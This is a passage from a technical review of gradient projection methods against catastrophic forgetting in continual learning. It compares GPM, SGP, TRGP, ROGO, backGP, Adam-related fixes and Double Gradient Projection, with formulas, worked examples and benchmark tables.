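where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of importances. The component of the gradient along direction $i$ shrinks to $1-\lambda_i$ of its size. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1 and $\alpha = 10$, the importances are 1, 0.825 and 0.55, so a new task can move along the three directions at 0%, 17.5% and 45% of normal speed. As $\alpha$ grows, every importance approaches 1 and SGP turns into GPM.

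After each new task, SGP measures how much energy the layer's new inputs have along each stored direction, converts this into an importance with the same formula, and adds it to the direction's old importance, up to a maximum of 1. A direction that gets an importance of 0.55 from each of two tasks therefore reaches the maximum and is permanently closed to updates. The layer still loses room to learn, but more slowly. After 20 tasks, about 37% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier were fully closed in one of Saha and Roy's networks, and about 18% in another.

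The exact guarantee holds only along directions with an importance of 1, and each layer has one of these after the first task. Updates along the other directions can change old outputs. Scaling slows this change but doesn't limit its total, so with enough steps the weights could move as far at 17.5% speed as at full speed. The protection therefore depends partly on training ending before that happens.

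### Reusing old weights through a learned scaling

Trust Region Gradient Projection (TRGP), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, leaves the protected weights alone and gives the new task its own rescaled copy of them. It first looks for related old tasks, layer by layer. Let the columns of $B_j$ be the directions of old task $j$. At the start of a new task, TRGP computes the gradient $G$ on one batch and treats task $j$ as related if

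$$\|G B_j B_j^\top\| \ge \epsilon_{\text{tr}} \|G\|.$$

Among the tasks that pass, it selects the two with the largest projections. For each of them it learns a small square matrix $Q_j$, and the layer then computes with the effective weights

$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \sum_j \left(W B_j Q_j B_j^\top - W B_j B_j^\top\right).$$

If $Q_j$ is the identity, the weights don't change. In the sign-flip example, $Q = -I$ gives weights of $-W$ on the shared subspace, which the second task needs and GPM could not reach. However, the scaling can only recombine what the old weights already compute on that subspace. TRGP has to learn anything else in the free directions, where it updates $W$ as GPM does.

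TRGP gives old tasks the same protection as GPM, because the network doesn't use the new scaling matrices when it processes old tasks' inputs. But the tasks no longer share a single set of weights. The network has to store scaling matrices for every task and be told which task an input belongs to, so that it can apply the right ones. Lin and colleagues list TRGP's capacity as 100% of the original network, the same as GPM's. Yang and colleagues also count the scaling matrices, and find that after 20 tasks on miniImageNet they amount to around 5,000% of the original number of parameters. The second count seems fairer, since TRGP can't reproduce its results on old tasks without the matrices.

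### Releasing part of the subspace

Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection (ROGO), which Yang and colleagues propose to avoid this growth, opens some protected directions to the new task and keeps the rest closed. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the released part of the protected subspace, the update is

$$G' = G - G\left(M M^\top - V V^\top\right).$$

If ROGO releases nothing, it is the same as GPM. To choose $V$, ROGO takes the main directions of the new task's gradients and finds the vectors in the protected subspace closest to them. It releases the vectors whose angle to the gradient directions is below a set limit, and repeats the search after some training because the gradients change.

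The old guarantee no longer holds along the released directions, which are the ones the new task will change most. ROGO changes the weights in the released part through a scaling matrix $S$, as TRGP does, and limits the damage by adding a penalty $\beta\|S - I\|^2$ to the loss to keep $S$ near the identity. When the task ends, ROGO merges the result into the shared weights, so the network doesn't grow, but the old outputs may change.

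Yang and colleagues varied the angle limit on split CIFAR-100. Their best setting released 26%, 11% and 14% of the protected directions in the three convolutional layers and at most 1% in the two fully connected ones. It gave an ACC of 74.0% and a BWT of −1.4 points. The loosest setting released 35% to 81% per layer and gave a BWT of −3.0 points. Its ACC was 72.0%, slightly below GPM's, so the extra forgetting had cancelled out the gain in plasticity. Dropping the penalty had a similar effect, with an ACC of 72.4% and a BWT of −3.0 points.

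### A null space common to all tasks' gradients

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Common Null Space of Gradients for Gradient Projection Methods*, build the free space from old gradients instead of old layer inputs. Their method, GPCNS, projects each new gradient into the common null space of the final gradients of all earlier tasks. If $G_k$ is a layer's gradient at the end of task $k$, a direction $v$ belongs to this space when

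$$G_k v = 0 \quad \text{for all } k < t.$$

With an orthonormal basis $N$ of such directions, the update is $G' = G N N^\top$.

Restricting updates to the common null space of the old tasks' gradients $G_k$ leaves at least as much room as projecting against every layer input. The rows of $G_k$ are weighted sums of task $k$'s inputs, so any direction orthogonal to all the inputs is also in the null space of $G_k$. The null space can also contain other directions, because errors on different examples can cancel in the sum. This cancellation also weakens the guarantee. A step inside the common null space leaves each old loss unchanged to first order at the weights where the gradient was computed, but individual outputs can change. If a task ended with a gradient of exactly zero, every direction would meet the condition and the task would have no protection.

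GPCNS had better plasticity than conventional projection methods on three benchmarks. Adding it to existing methods improved both their average accuracy (ACC) and their backward transfer (BWT), which suggests that the gradients carry information that the layer inputs lack. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity* proposed an earlier version of the idea, called AdNS. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023), AdNS uses the shared part of the previous and current null spaces.

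### Small singular values and selective projection

The method of Pham and colleagues, called NESS, writes the weight change for a task as $\Delta W = V U^\top$, with a fixed $U$ and a trained $V$. A direction qualifies as a column of $U$ if its singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_i \le \epsilon_1 \|I\|_F,$$

where $\|I\|_F^2$ is the total energy of the old layer inputs. The best values of $\epsilon_1$ were 0.001 and 0.0005. At 0.001, each free direction holds at most a millionth of the energy, whereas GPM at a threshold of 0.97 can leave up to 3% of it unprotected in total. The dial still has to be set: Pham and colleagues report very high forgetting when $\epsilon_1$ is large and difficulty learning new tasks when it is too small.

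In exchange for exactness, NESS offers the bound on output changes described in the previous section. On split CIFAR-100 it reached 72.5% with a BWT of 0.0 points, compared with 71.6% and −0.3 for GPM in the same experiments. It gains a little stability, then, and hardly any plasticity. It also needs the inputs of earlier tasks for one forward pass per task, which Pham and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. (Their pseudocode collects inputs from the current task instead. This would protect the wrong data, so it is probably a slip.)

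Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, project only some of the updates. Their optimiser, SFAO, stores past gradients as OGD does and compares each new gradient $g$ with a random sample of them. With $s$ as the highest cosine similarity in the sample, the update is

$$u = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } s > \lambda_{\text{accept}} \\ (I - P)\,g & \text{if } \lambda_{\text{proj}} < s \le \lambda_{\text{accept}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \le \lambda_{\text{proj}}, \end{cases}$$

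where $P$ projects onto the span of the stored gradients. A new task whose gradient agrees with an old one can therefore use the shared directions freely, which helps in just the case where strict projection does worst.

But the test uses the maximum similarity, so a new gradient can pass by matching one stored gradient even if it conflicts with others. If the stored gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, a new gradient of $(1, 0)$ matches the first and passes, although the step raises the loss behind the second. Singh and colleagues argue that acceptance is safe because even the worst sampled similarity is non-negative, but that would follow only if the test used the minimum. The first-order guarantee holds only for the steps that SFAO projects or discards.

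SFAO cuts memory by 90%, but its accuracy results are mixed. On handwritten digits split into five tasks, its final accuracy averaged 80.5%, against 68.0% for OGD and 75.7% for unprotected training. On three tasks of permuted MNIST, neither projection method beat unprotected training: SFAO averaged 79.4% and OGD 80.1%, against 80.3% without protection. Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 97.0% on the split digits and 94.3% on permuted MNIST.

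### What the relaxations gain on split CIFAR-100

SGP, TRGP and ROGO all have results on split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, a five-layer AlexNet-type network and a separate output layer for each task. The papers report BWT in different units. Saha and Roy give SGP's as a fraction, −0.01, which is −1 percentage point, and Lin and colleagues give TRGP's as −0.9 percentage points, so the two methods forget about equally. The table gives all results in percentage points and adds the reruns by Pham and colleagues.

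| Method | ACC, own paper | BWT, own paper | ACC, rerun | BWT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.5% | 0 | 71.6% | −0.3 |
| SGP | 76.1% | −1 | 76.0% | −1.2 |
| TRGP | 74.5% | −0.9 | 75.2% | +0.1 |
| ROGO | 74.0% | −1.4 | – | – |

SGP closes about half of the gap between GPM and joint training, with one point of forgetting. The gain comes from learning new tasks better. Just after training on a task, SGP's accuracy on it is about 5 points higher than GPM's. Saha and Roy trained SGP with a larger step size than GPM (0.05 against 0.01), which may account for part of this difference, though the difference is at least as large in the rerun. SGP takes 16% more training time than GPM here, compared with about 65% more for TRGP.

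The advantage doesn't appear on every task sequence. In Pham and colleagues' reruns on miniImageNet, GPM scored 63.6%, SGP 64.5% and TRGP 62.7%, and each varied by more than 2 points between runs. On 5-Datasets, SGP did no better than GPM (90.5% against 90.6%), while TRGP reached 92.8%.

All of these scores are for the task-incremental setting. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that projection methods are mainly designed for this setting, but that even there TRGP is significantly less accurate than some methods that set aside separate parameters for each task.

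## Where forgetting still gets through: the backward pass and the optimiser

SGP and ROGO allow some forgetting in exchange for plasticity. Forgetting also occurs where a method is meant to prevent it. GPM and related methods project only the input side of a layer's gradient, so anything an approximate projection fails to remove can still change the outputs that the old task depends on most. The Adam optimiser can also undo part of the projection, because it rescales the projected gradient before applying it to the weights.

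### Updates that hit the old task where it is most sensitive

When training on a task ends, its loss is near a minimum, so the first derivatives are close to zero. How much a later weight change raises that loss then depends on the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix $H$. Moving the weights a distance $d$ along one of its eigenvectors raises the loss by about $\lambda d^2/2$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. In a trained network, the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest.

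Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, split the forgetting caused by a weight change $\Delta$ into three factors:

$$L_{\text{old}}(w+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(w) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, A \,\|\Delta\|^2\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{n\,\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

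Here $n$ is the number of weights and $\operatorname{tr}(H)/n$ is the average curvature along a random direction. The alignment $A$ is the ratio of the actual damage to the average damage from a random step of the same length.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and no curvature in the others. A random step of length 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.0005 on average. A step of the same length along the curved direction raises it by 0.5, so $A$ is 1,000. If only a tenth of the step's squared length lies along that direction, $A$ is still 100.

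Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates align with steep directions far more than the rarity of those directions would suggest. They trained three image classifiers of different designs on one CIFAR-100 task and then on another. Nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, and $A$ was around 1,000. The alignment persisted when the new task was to judge the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't fully explain it.

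They call this "adversarial alignment" because the updates behave like an attack on the old task's weak points, though they change the weights rather than the inputs. They measured forgetting on ordinary images, so the result doesn't show whether a network stays robust to adversarially altered ones.

### How low-rank weights cause the alignment

The old weights are the only thing that training on the new task inherits from the old one. To see what they carry over, Peng and colleagues analyse a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. For layer $i$, the new task's gradient is

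$$G_i = (W_L \cdots W_{i+1})^\top \, E X^\top \, (W_{i-1} \cdots W_1)^\top,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the new inputs and those of $E$ are the errors at the output. The layers below $i$ enter through the forward pass, and the layers above it through the backward pass. The same two products determine the old loss's curvature, because a change $\Delta W_i$ moves the output for an old input $x$ by $(W_L \cdots W_{i+1})\,\Delta W_i\,(W_{i-1} \cdots W_1)\,x$.

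Training with the usual penalty on large weights tends to produce matrices of low effective rank, which amplify a few directions and suppress the others. Multiplying several such matrices widens this gap. If every layer scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, five layers scale them by 32 and 0.03. The new gradient and the old task's steep directions therefore end up in the same small subspace, almost regardless of the new data.

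For layers of width $d$, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the alignment at the first step of the new task:

$$A \;\gtrsim\; \frac{n}{2\,d\,r}, \qquad r = \operatorname{erank}\!\left(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\right).$$

$\Sigma$ holds the singular values of the correlation between the old inputs and labels, and erank is a soft count of the large ones. With a single layer, the exponent is zero, so all the values count equally, $r = d$ and the bound is 0.5. With two layers, for 784-pixel digits in ten classes, $r$ is at most 10 and the bound is at least 78. In experiments with linear networks, adding a second layer produced the same jump.

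The theory covers only the first training step in deep linear networks, and only new tasks made by randomly rotating the old inputs. Peng and colleagues also measured the alignment in nonlinear networks, so its existence doesn't depend on the linear theory, but they leave open how it arises there.

### Projecting the output side as well

Standard projection addresses the forward product by removing the old layer inputs from the gradient. In Peng and colleagues' measurements on split CIFAR-100, Adam-NSCL reduced the alignment $A$ from about 1,000 to about 100. The backward product causes much of the remaining alignment, especially in early layers, which have many layers above them and few below.

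An exact projection would make this harmless, but practical methods still allow updates along the weaker input directions. The damage from these updates depends on which outputs they change.

Backward gradient projection (backGP), the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, restricts those outputs. After each task it computes the error vectors $\delta$, the derivatives of the old loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and adds them to a running matrix $M = \sum \delta\delta^\top$. The eigenvectors of $M$ with large eigenvalues are the output directions to which the old tasks are sensitive. backGP leaves free only the weakest directions, up to a set share of the eigenvalue total. If $B$ projects onto them and $F$ is the usual projection on the input side, the update is

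$$G' = B\,G\,F.$$

Suppose that after $F$ is applied, an update would still move a layer's two outputs by $(0.03, 0.04)$ on an old image, and the old loss is sensitive only to the first output. $B$ removes the first entry, so the outputs move by $(0, 0.04)$ and the old loss stays the same to first order.

A possible weakness is that $M$ gives the most weight to the examples and tasks the network fits worst, because the error vectors shrink as the fit improves.

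Peng and colleagues tested backGP on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network than those in the earlier comparisons. They also added spectral regularisation, a penalty $\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$ that pushes each matrix's singular values towards 1, which discourages low rank. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, all with spectral regularisation.

| Method | ACC | BWT (points) | Accuracy just after learning |
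|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-NSCL | 81.96% | −8.44 | 89.55% |
| Adam-NSCL + backGP | 86.61% | −1.43 | 87.89% |
| GPM | 80.19% | −8.97 | 89.16% |
| GPM + backGP | 86.32% | −0.85 | 87.17% |
| SGP | 84.43% | −5.07 | 89.50% |
| SGP + backGP | 87.37% | −1.06 | 88.43% |

The BWT figures for GPM and SGP look slightly too small in magnitude. They equal the difference between the two accuracy columns, which averages the loss over all ten tasks instead of the nine that can be forgotten. GPM's corrected figures go from −10.0 to −0.9, and the conclusion doesn't change.

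backGP costs one to two points of plasticity here and recovers far more in retained accuracy. The trade is less favourable on TinyImageNet split into 25 tasks. GPM's accuracy just after learning fell from 77.0% to 72.8% there, although its ACC still rose from 63.5% to 72.7%. Averaged over three benchmarks and three methods, backGP raised ACC by 5.9 points. The 12.7 points in the paper's abstract include the gain from spectral regularisation.

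Peng and colleagues also tracked all three factors of the decomposition during training. backGP lowered the alignment, while update size and average curvature stayed the same or rose, so the reduction in forgetting seems to come from the lower alignment.

GPM's BWT of zero on split CIFAR-100 came from an AlexNet-type network. In these results, ConvNeXt learns new tasks much better but forgets more, even though, after the first task, Peng and colleagues froze all its biases, every layer with fewer than 64 inputs or outputs, and the first linear layer of each block. They report that the existing projection methods still forgot catastrophically when those first linear layers were not frozen.

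### How Adam rescales a projected gradient

Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one step size, so a projected gradient gives a projected step. Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on two running averages:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

The square, square root and division apply to each entry separately, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A correction for the early steps makes $m = g$ and $v = g^2$ on the first step.

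If the gradient for one weight stays at 4, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 4, and the weight moves by $\eta$ per step. If a method halves the gradient to protect that weight, both become 2 and the weight still moves by almost exactly $\eta$, so the protection is lost. This affects methods that weaken a gradient without removing it, as SGP does along most of its stored directions.

In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) work out how Adam's effective step size changes when a method removes a fraction $p$ (the protection strength) of the gradient along a protected direction. The step size along that direction grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which cancels the reduction in the gradient. The formula is exact only when the direction coincides with a single weight, but measured values were within 8% of it for $p$ from 0.1 to 0.8.

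Completely removing the gradient's component along protected directions doesn't solve the problem either, because these directions usually involve many weights at once. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, with $(2, 1)$ as the protected direction. A gradient of $(1, -2)$ is at right angles to it, so the projection leaves the gradient unchanged. Adam's first step then divides each entry by its absolute value, giving $(1, -1)$. The dot product of $(1, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$ is 1, so the output for the old input $(2, 1)$ changes. A tenth of the step's squared length lies in the protected direction.

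Such leaks also occur in real networks. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving planners, reports that with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, 10.4% of the update to one group of weight matrices lay in the protected subspace. The projected gradient had almost no component there, and plain gradient descent leaked no more than rounding error.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger leak. They trained a small language model for 60 Adam steps while protecting 99% of the singular directions of its weight matrices. When they projected the gradient before Adam, 69% of the final weight change lay outside the permitted subspace, compared with 98% without projection. The share is probably so high because their method leaves so few directions free to change.

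### A repair that changes what Adam measures

Hu and colleagues' repair feeds the projected gradient into $m$ but the original gradient into $v$. In the halving example, $m$ falls to 2 while $\sqrt{v}$ stays at 4, so the step is halved as intended. They combine this with a variable protection strength,

$$p = 0.5\,(1 - s),$$

where $s$ is a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the protected subspace. The method therefore never removes more than half of a protected component, and it removes less when the tasks overlap.

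Their main tests train a language model with 256 million parameters on eight domains of text in sequence, including Wikipedia, news and arXiv papers. They measure forgetting as the average drop from a domain's best score to its final score. The table shows the hardest version, in which consecutive domains overlap heavily.

| Gradient fed into $v$ | Protection strength | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
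| Original, no projection | none | 13.2 |
| Projected | fixed | 12.6 |
| Projected | variable | 10.8 |
| Original | fixed | 14.1 |
| Original | variable | 9.4 |

Two published projection methods did little better than no protection, at 12.5 and 12.8. Replaying 0.5% of the old data gave 11.6. Changing the input to $v$ accounts for only part of the repair. With a fixed strength, this change made forgetting worse than no protection, but with a variable strength it improved the result by 1.4.

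Weaker protection reduces forgetting, probably because training on overlapping text also reinforces what the model learned from the old domain, and blocking the shared directions prevents this. When Hu and colleagues mixed old text into the new domain, forgetting without any protection fell from 12.6 to 6.9 as the old text's share rose from 0 to 80%.

On the ordinary eight-domain sequence, the variable strength stays close to its maximum, so the choice of input to $v$ matters more. Forgetting was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the projected gradient in both $m$ and $v$, and 9.1 with the repair. Using a blend of three quarters original gradient and one quarter projected gradient in $v$ gave 9.9. Because $m$ was computed the same way throughout, this is good evidence that the input to $v$ affects forgetting.

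Its exact contribution is less certain. The repair also reduced forgetting by 0.9 under gradient descent with momentum, which has no $v$ to correct, so some other difference between the two set-ups must be contributing. Hu and colleagues also report two results, 12.1 and 13.4, for what appears to be the same control, which uses the original gradient in $m$ and the projected one in $v$. The hard test is also unusual, because 94% of its transitions have an overlap above 0.4, compared with 12% in their ordinary sequences.

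### Projecting after Adam

Hu and colleagues' repair restores the size of the step but not its direction. Suppose the original gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the protected direction is again $(2, 1)$. Full projection gives $m = (1, -2)$, while $\sqrt{v}$ on the first step is $(3, 1)$. Adam's step is then proportional to $(0.33, -2)$. The dot product of this vector with $(2, 1)$ is −1.33, so the old output still changes.

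Projecting last avoids both problems. Adam turns the original gradient $(3, -1)$ into $(1, -1)$, and projection turns that into $(0.6, -1.2)$, which is at right angles to $(2, 1)$. Adam-NSCL, as Wang and colleagues published it, uses this order, so Adam's averages use only the original gradient.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless list Adam-NSCL, which scored 12.5 in the hard test, among the methods that feed a projected gradient into both averages. Either they tested a version with the order reversed, or something other than Adam's rescaling caused the poor result. So the score is not evidence that Adam undoes the projection in the published method.

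Chavan and colleagues compared projecting before and after Adam computes its step. Projecting the finished step left none of the weight change in the protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.13. Projecting only the gradient raised that loss by 0.72, and training without projection raised it by 13.0. Projecting both the gradient and the finished step also kept weight changes out of the protected directions, but the loss rose by 3.28. They attribute this larger rise to badly scaled steps, because $v$ was computed from only the projected gradient. The test was small, with eight training examples, but the result agrees with the algebra.

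Projecting last can raise the loss on the new task. Wang and colleagues prove that the projected update never points against Adam's own update, but it can point against the gradient, because Adam's update is not the gradient. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$, Adam's first step follows $(1, 1)$, and removing the part along $(2, 1)$ leaves $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The dot product of this vector with the gradient is −0.2, so subtracting it from the weights raises the new loss slightly. Training losses did fall in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so such steps can't have outweighed the ones that lowered the loss.

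The order also doesn't help when the null space is only approximate. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, Adam-NSCL still lost more than 8 points on old tasks until they added backGP.

### Weight decay and normalisation layers

AdamW's weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This change doesn't come from the gradient, so projecting the gradient can't remove it. The output $Wx$ for an old input shrinks by the same fraction. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink the weights by about 0.5%. This effect may often be small. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) reports that its method, which projects before AdamW, remains effective with weight decay switched on. Chavan and colleagues project the entire weight change, including the decay.

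Normalisation layers can also change old outputs. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's activations and then multiplies it by a learned factor. If training on a new task raises that factor from 1 to 1.1, the channel's output rises by 10% on old images as well, no matter how the method projects the other weights. Peng and colleagues note that projection methods don't protect these parameters, and they chose ConvNeXt over the usual ResNets partly to avoid batch normalisation.

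## Projecting a second time to keep input gradients unchanged

Even when gradient projection works perfectly, it only keeps the network's outputs on old images the same. Those outputs may still become more sensitive to small changes in the images. Double Gradient Projection (DGP) adds a second set of protected directions to keep that sensitivity the same.

Ru and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that defences such as the gradient penalty make a network robust by smoothing its input gradients (which they call "sample gradients"), so the robustness should last if later training doesn't change the input gradients on old images. "Smooth" has the same sense here as in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which tested the gradient penalty as a defence. A smooth gradient has few extreme values, though it may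 still change quickly between nearby images.

The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the product of two factors: the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input. The first factor depends only on the label and the outputs, and ordinary projection already keeps the outputs fixed. If DGP also keeps the second factor fixed, the gradient of the loss stays the same.

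### Evidence that input gradients carry robustness

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports an empirical one-to-one relationship between the average size of a network's gradients and its vulnerability to attack. The closest parallel to DGP comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy another, the teacher. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a student that copies only a robust teacher's outputs loses most of the robustness. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under PGD was 6.0%. When the student also had to match the teacher's loss gradient with respect to the image, robust accuracy rose to 17.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 1.5% to 37.5% on ImageNet.

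In DGP, the network before a new task is the teacher, and the same network afterwards is the student. Shao and colleagues prove that a student that perfectly copies its teacher is at least as robust, if both networks are linear throughout the region the attacker can reach. Without that assumption, they can only bound the difference between the two losses, and the bound grows as either network becomes less linear. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) also transferred robustness by training a student's input gradients to resemble a robust teacher's, even between different tasks and architectures.

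There is less evidence that the gradient penalty gives DGP's networks much robustness to preserve. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made on other networks but seemed vulnerable to examples made on themselves. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results from the penalty on ImageNet, with 51.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. But their network had smooth activation functions, whereas all of DGP's networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. When they tried the penalty on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, its clean accuracy fell steeply and its robust accuracy barely rose. With a smooth activation, the same network did almost as well under the penalty as under adversarial training.

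### The second constraint

Write $x^l$ for the input to layer $l$, so that $x^1$ is the image $x$ and $x^{l+1} = \varphi(W^l x^l)$. The derivatives of all of a layer's outputs with respect to all of its inputs form a matrix called the layer's Jacobian. In this case it is $D^l W^l$, where the diagonal matrix $D^l$ contains the slope of $\varphi$ at each unit. ReLU passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, so the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The input gradient of a network with $L$ layers is the product of the Jacobians:

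$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x} = W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1} \cdots D^1 W^1.$$

Let $J^l = \partial x^l / \partial x$ be the part of this product that lies below layer $l$. It has one row for each of the layer's inputs and one column for each feature of the image, and it can be built up one layer at a time:

$$J^{l+1} = D^l W^l J^l.$$

Suppose training on a new task changes $W^l$ by $\Delta W^l$, while $D^l$ and $J^l$ stay the same. Then $J^{l+1}$ changes by $D^l\,\Delta W^l J^l$, which is zero if

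$$\Delta W^l J^l = 0.$$

This is DGP's second constraint. It has the same form as the output constraint, $\Delta W^l x^l = 0$, with the columns of $J^l$ in place of the layer input. If it holds for every old image at every layer, the input gradients on those images don't change.

The argument assumes that $D^l$ stays the same, meaning that the same ReLU units are active on each old image as before. The output constraint ensures this by fixing the value each unit receives. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, with value 1, and two first-layer units respond to it with values of 1 and 2. Both have a slope of 1 with respect to the pixel, and the second also has a bias of 1. A unit in the next layer has weights $(1, -0.4)$, so it receives $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and is active, with a slope of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Changing its weights by $(0.5, -0.5)$ satisfies the second constraint, because $0.5 -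 0.5 = 0$. But the unit now receives $1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$ and switches off, so its slope drops to zero. The output constraint rules out this change, because $(0.5, -0.5)$ times the layer input $(1, 2)$ is $-0.5$, not 0.

The example depends on the bias. In a ReLU network with no biases or normalisation layers, $x^l = J^l x$, so any update that fully satisfies the second constraint also satisfies the first. Ru and colleagues use no biases, and only their miniImageNet network has batch normalisation. They still need both constraints because they enforce only a weaker form of the second.

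### Why each task gets its own first layer

The second constraint prevents any update to the first layer. That layer's input is the image itself, so $J^1$ is the identity matrix and the constraint becomes $\Delta W^1 = 0$. GPM allows first-layer updates that don't change the layer's response to the old images. But an attacker can alter any pixel, so any change to the first layer's weights changes its response to some alteration.

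This means either freezing the first layer after the first task or giving each task its own first layer. Ru and colleagues chose separate layers because freezing seriously weakened learning on later tasks. The network therefore needs the task label for each image, even on permuted MNIST, where GPM didn't need it. Ru and colleagues also gave the other methods in their comparison separate first layers, so this doesn't give DGP an advantage over them.

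The separate first layers make some of the tests easier for every method. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs. Its first layer has 200,704 weights, and the two shared layers have 68,096 between them. With ten tasks, the total is about 2 million weights, about 97% of them in the separate first layers. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) give the same total for DGP in *SHIELD*. Ten separate networks would forget nothing and would need 2.7 million weights, only 30% more.

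Permuted MNIST is an extreme case because its tasks differ only in how their pixels are shuffled. A new first layer can undo the shuffle by using the first task's weights, rearranged to match the new pixel order. The shared layers would then receive the same values as before and wouldn't need to change. Training may not find this solution, but its existence means the new tasks don't inherently conflict with the old one.

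The CIFAR-100 network is a better test of projection. Its first layer has 1,536 weights per task, so the ten copies make up about 0.3% of the network's 5.5 million weights. Ten separate networks would have about 53 million weights.

### Protecting only the sum of the derivatives

Storing the directions in $J^l$ takes far more computation than storing those in $x^l$, because each image contributes one column per pixel instead of a single vector. With 300 sample images of 784 pixels, the matrix for a 256-input layer has 235,200 columns. Ru and colleagues judged SVD too slow for such matrices.

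The full constraint would also leave the network very little room to learn. For the second layer, $J^2 = D^1 W^1$. If the weight vectors of the active first-layer units are linearly independent, which is likely with 784 inputs and 256 units, $\Delta W^2 J^2 = 0$ keeps every weight leaving an active unit unchanged. If a unit is active on even one sample image, none of its outgoing weights can then change, and 300 images probably activate most of the units. An energy threshold below 1 would relax the constraint, but Ru and colleagues don't use the full matrix in their experiments.

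Instead, they add up the columns of $J^l$. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, each image contributes a single vector

$$s^l = J^l\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad s^{l+1} = D^l W^l s^l,$$

and the constraint becomes $\Delta W^l s^l = 0$. The matrix for SVD now has 300 columns instead of 235,200. Ru and colleagues call the full version a "stringent guarantee" and this one a "weak guarantee", and report that the weak one was enough for good results in their experiments.

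The sum $s^l$ is the layer's response when every pixel gets brighter by the same small amount, so DGP protects the network's response to a uniform brightness change. In a ReLU network without biases, $x^l = J^l x$, so the layer input is also the response to scaling the whole image up or down. The output constraint therefore protects that response for each image. An attacker can change a handwritten digit in 784 independent directions and has no reason to choose either of these two.

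*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that the relevant measure of gradient size under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The absolute value of the ordinary sum can't exceed this norm, but it can be much smaller when positive and negative entries cancel. So the norm can grow even if the sum stays fixed.

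### A small network that passes both checks and loses its robustness

The following example is a derivation from the two constraints and not a finding of Ru and colleagues. Take an image with three pixels, $x = (2, 1, 1)$, and a network with the score

$$f(x) = w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad w = (1, 0, 0).$$

The first layer passes the pixels on unchanged. It stays fixed, as a task's own first layer does in DGP. The weights $w$ belong to a shared layer. The network assigns the image to the correct class if the score is at least 1.

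All three units are active, so the layer input is $(2, 1, 1)$ and the summed derivative is $(1, 1, 1)$. Suppose a new task changes the weights by $\Delta w = (0, 5, -5)$. This change has a dot product of zero with both vectors, so DGP allows it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 5, -5)$ |
| Score on the original image | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the input gradient's entries | 1 | 1 |
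| Sum of their absolute values | 1 | 11 |
| Lowest score at a budget of 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

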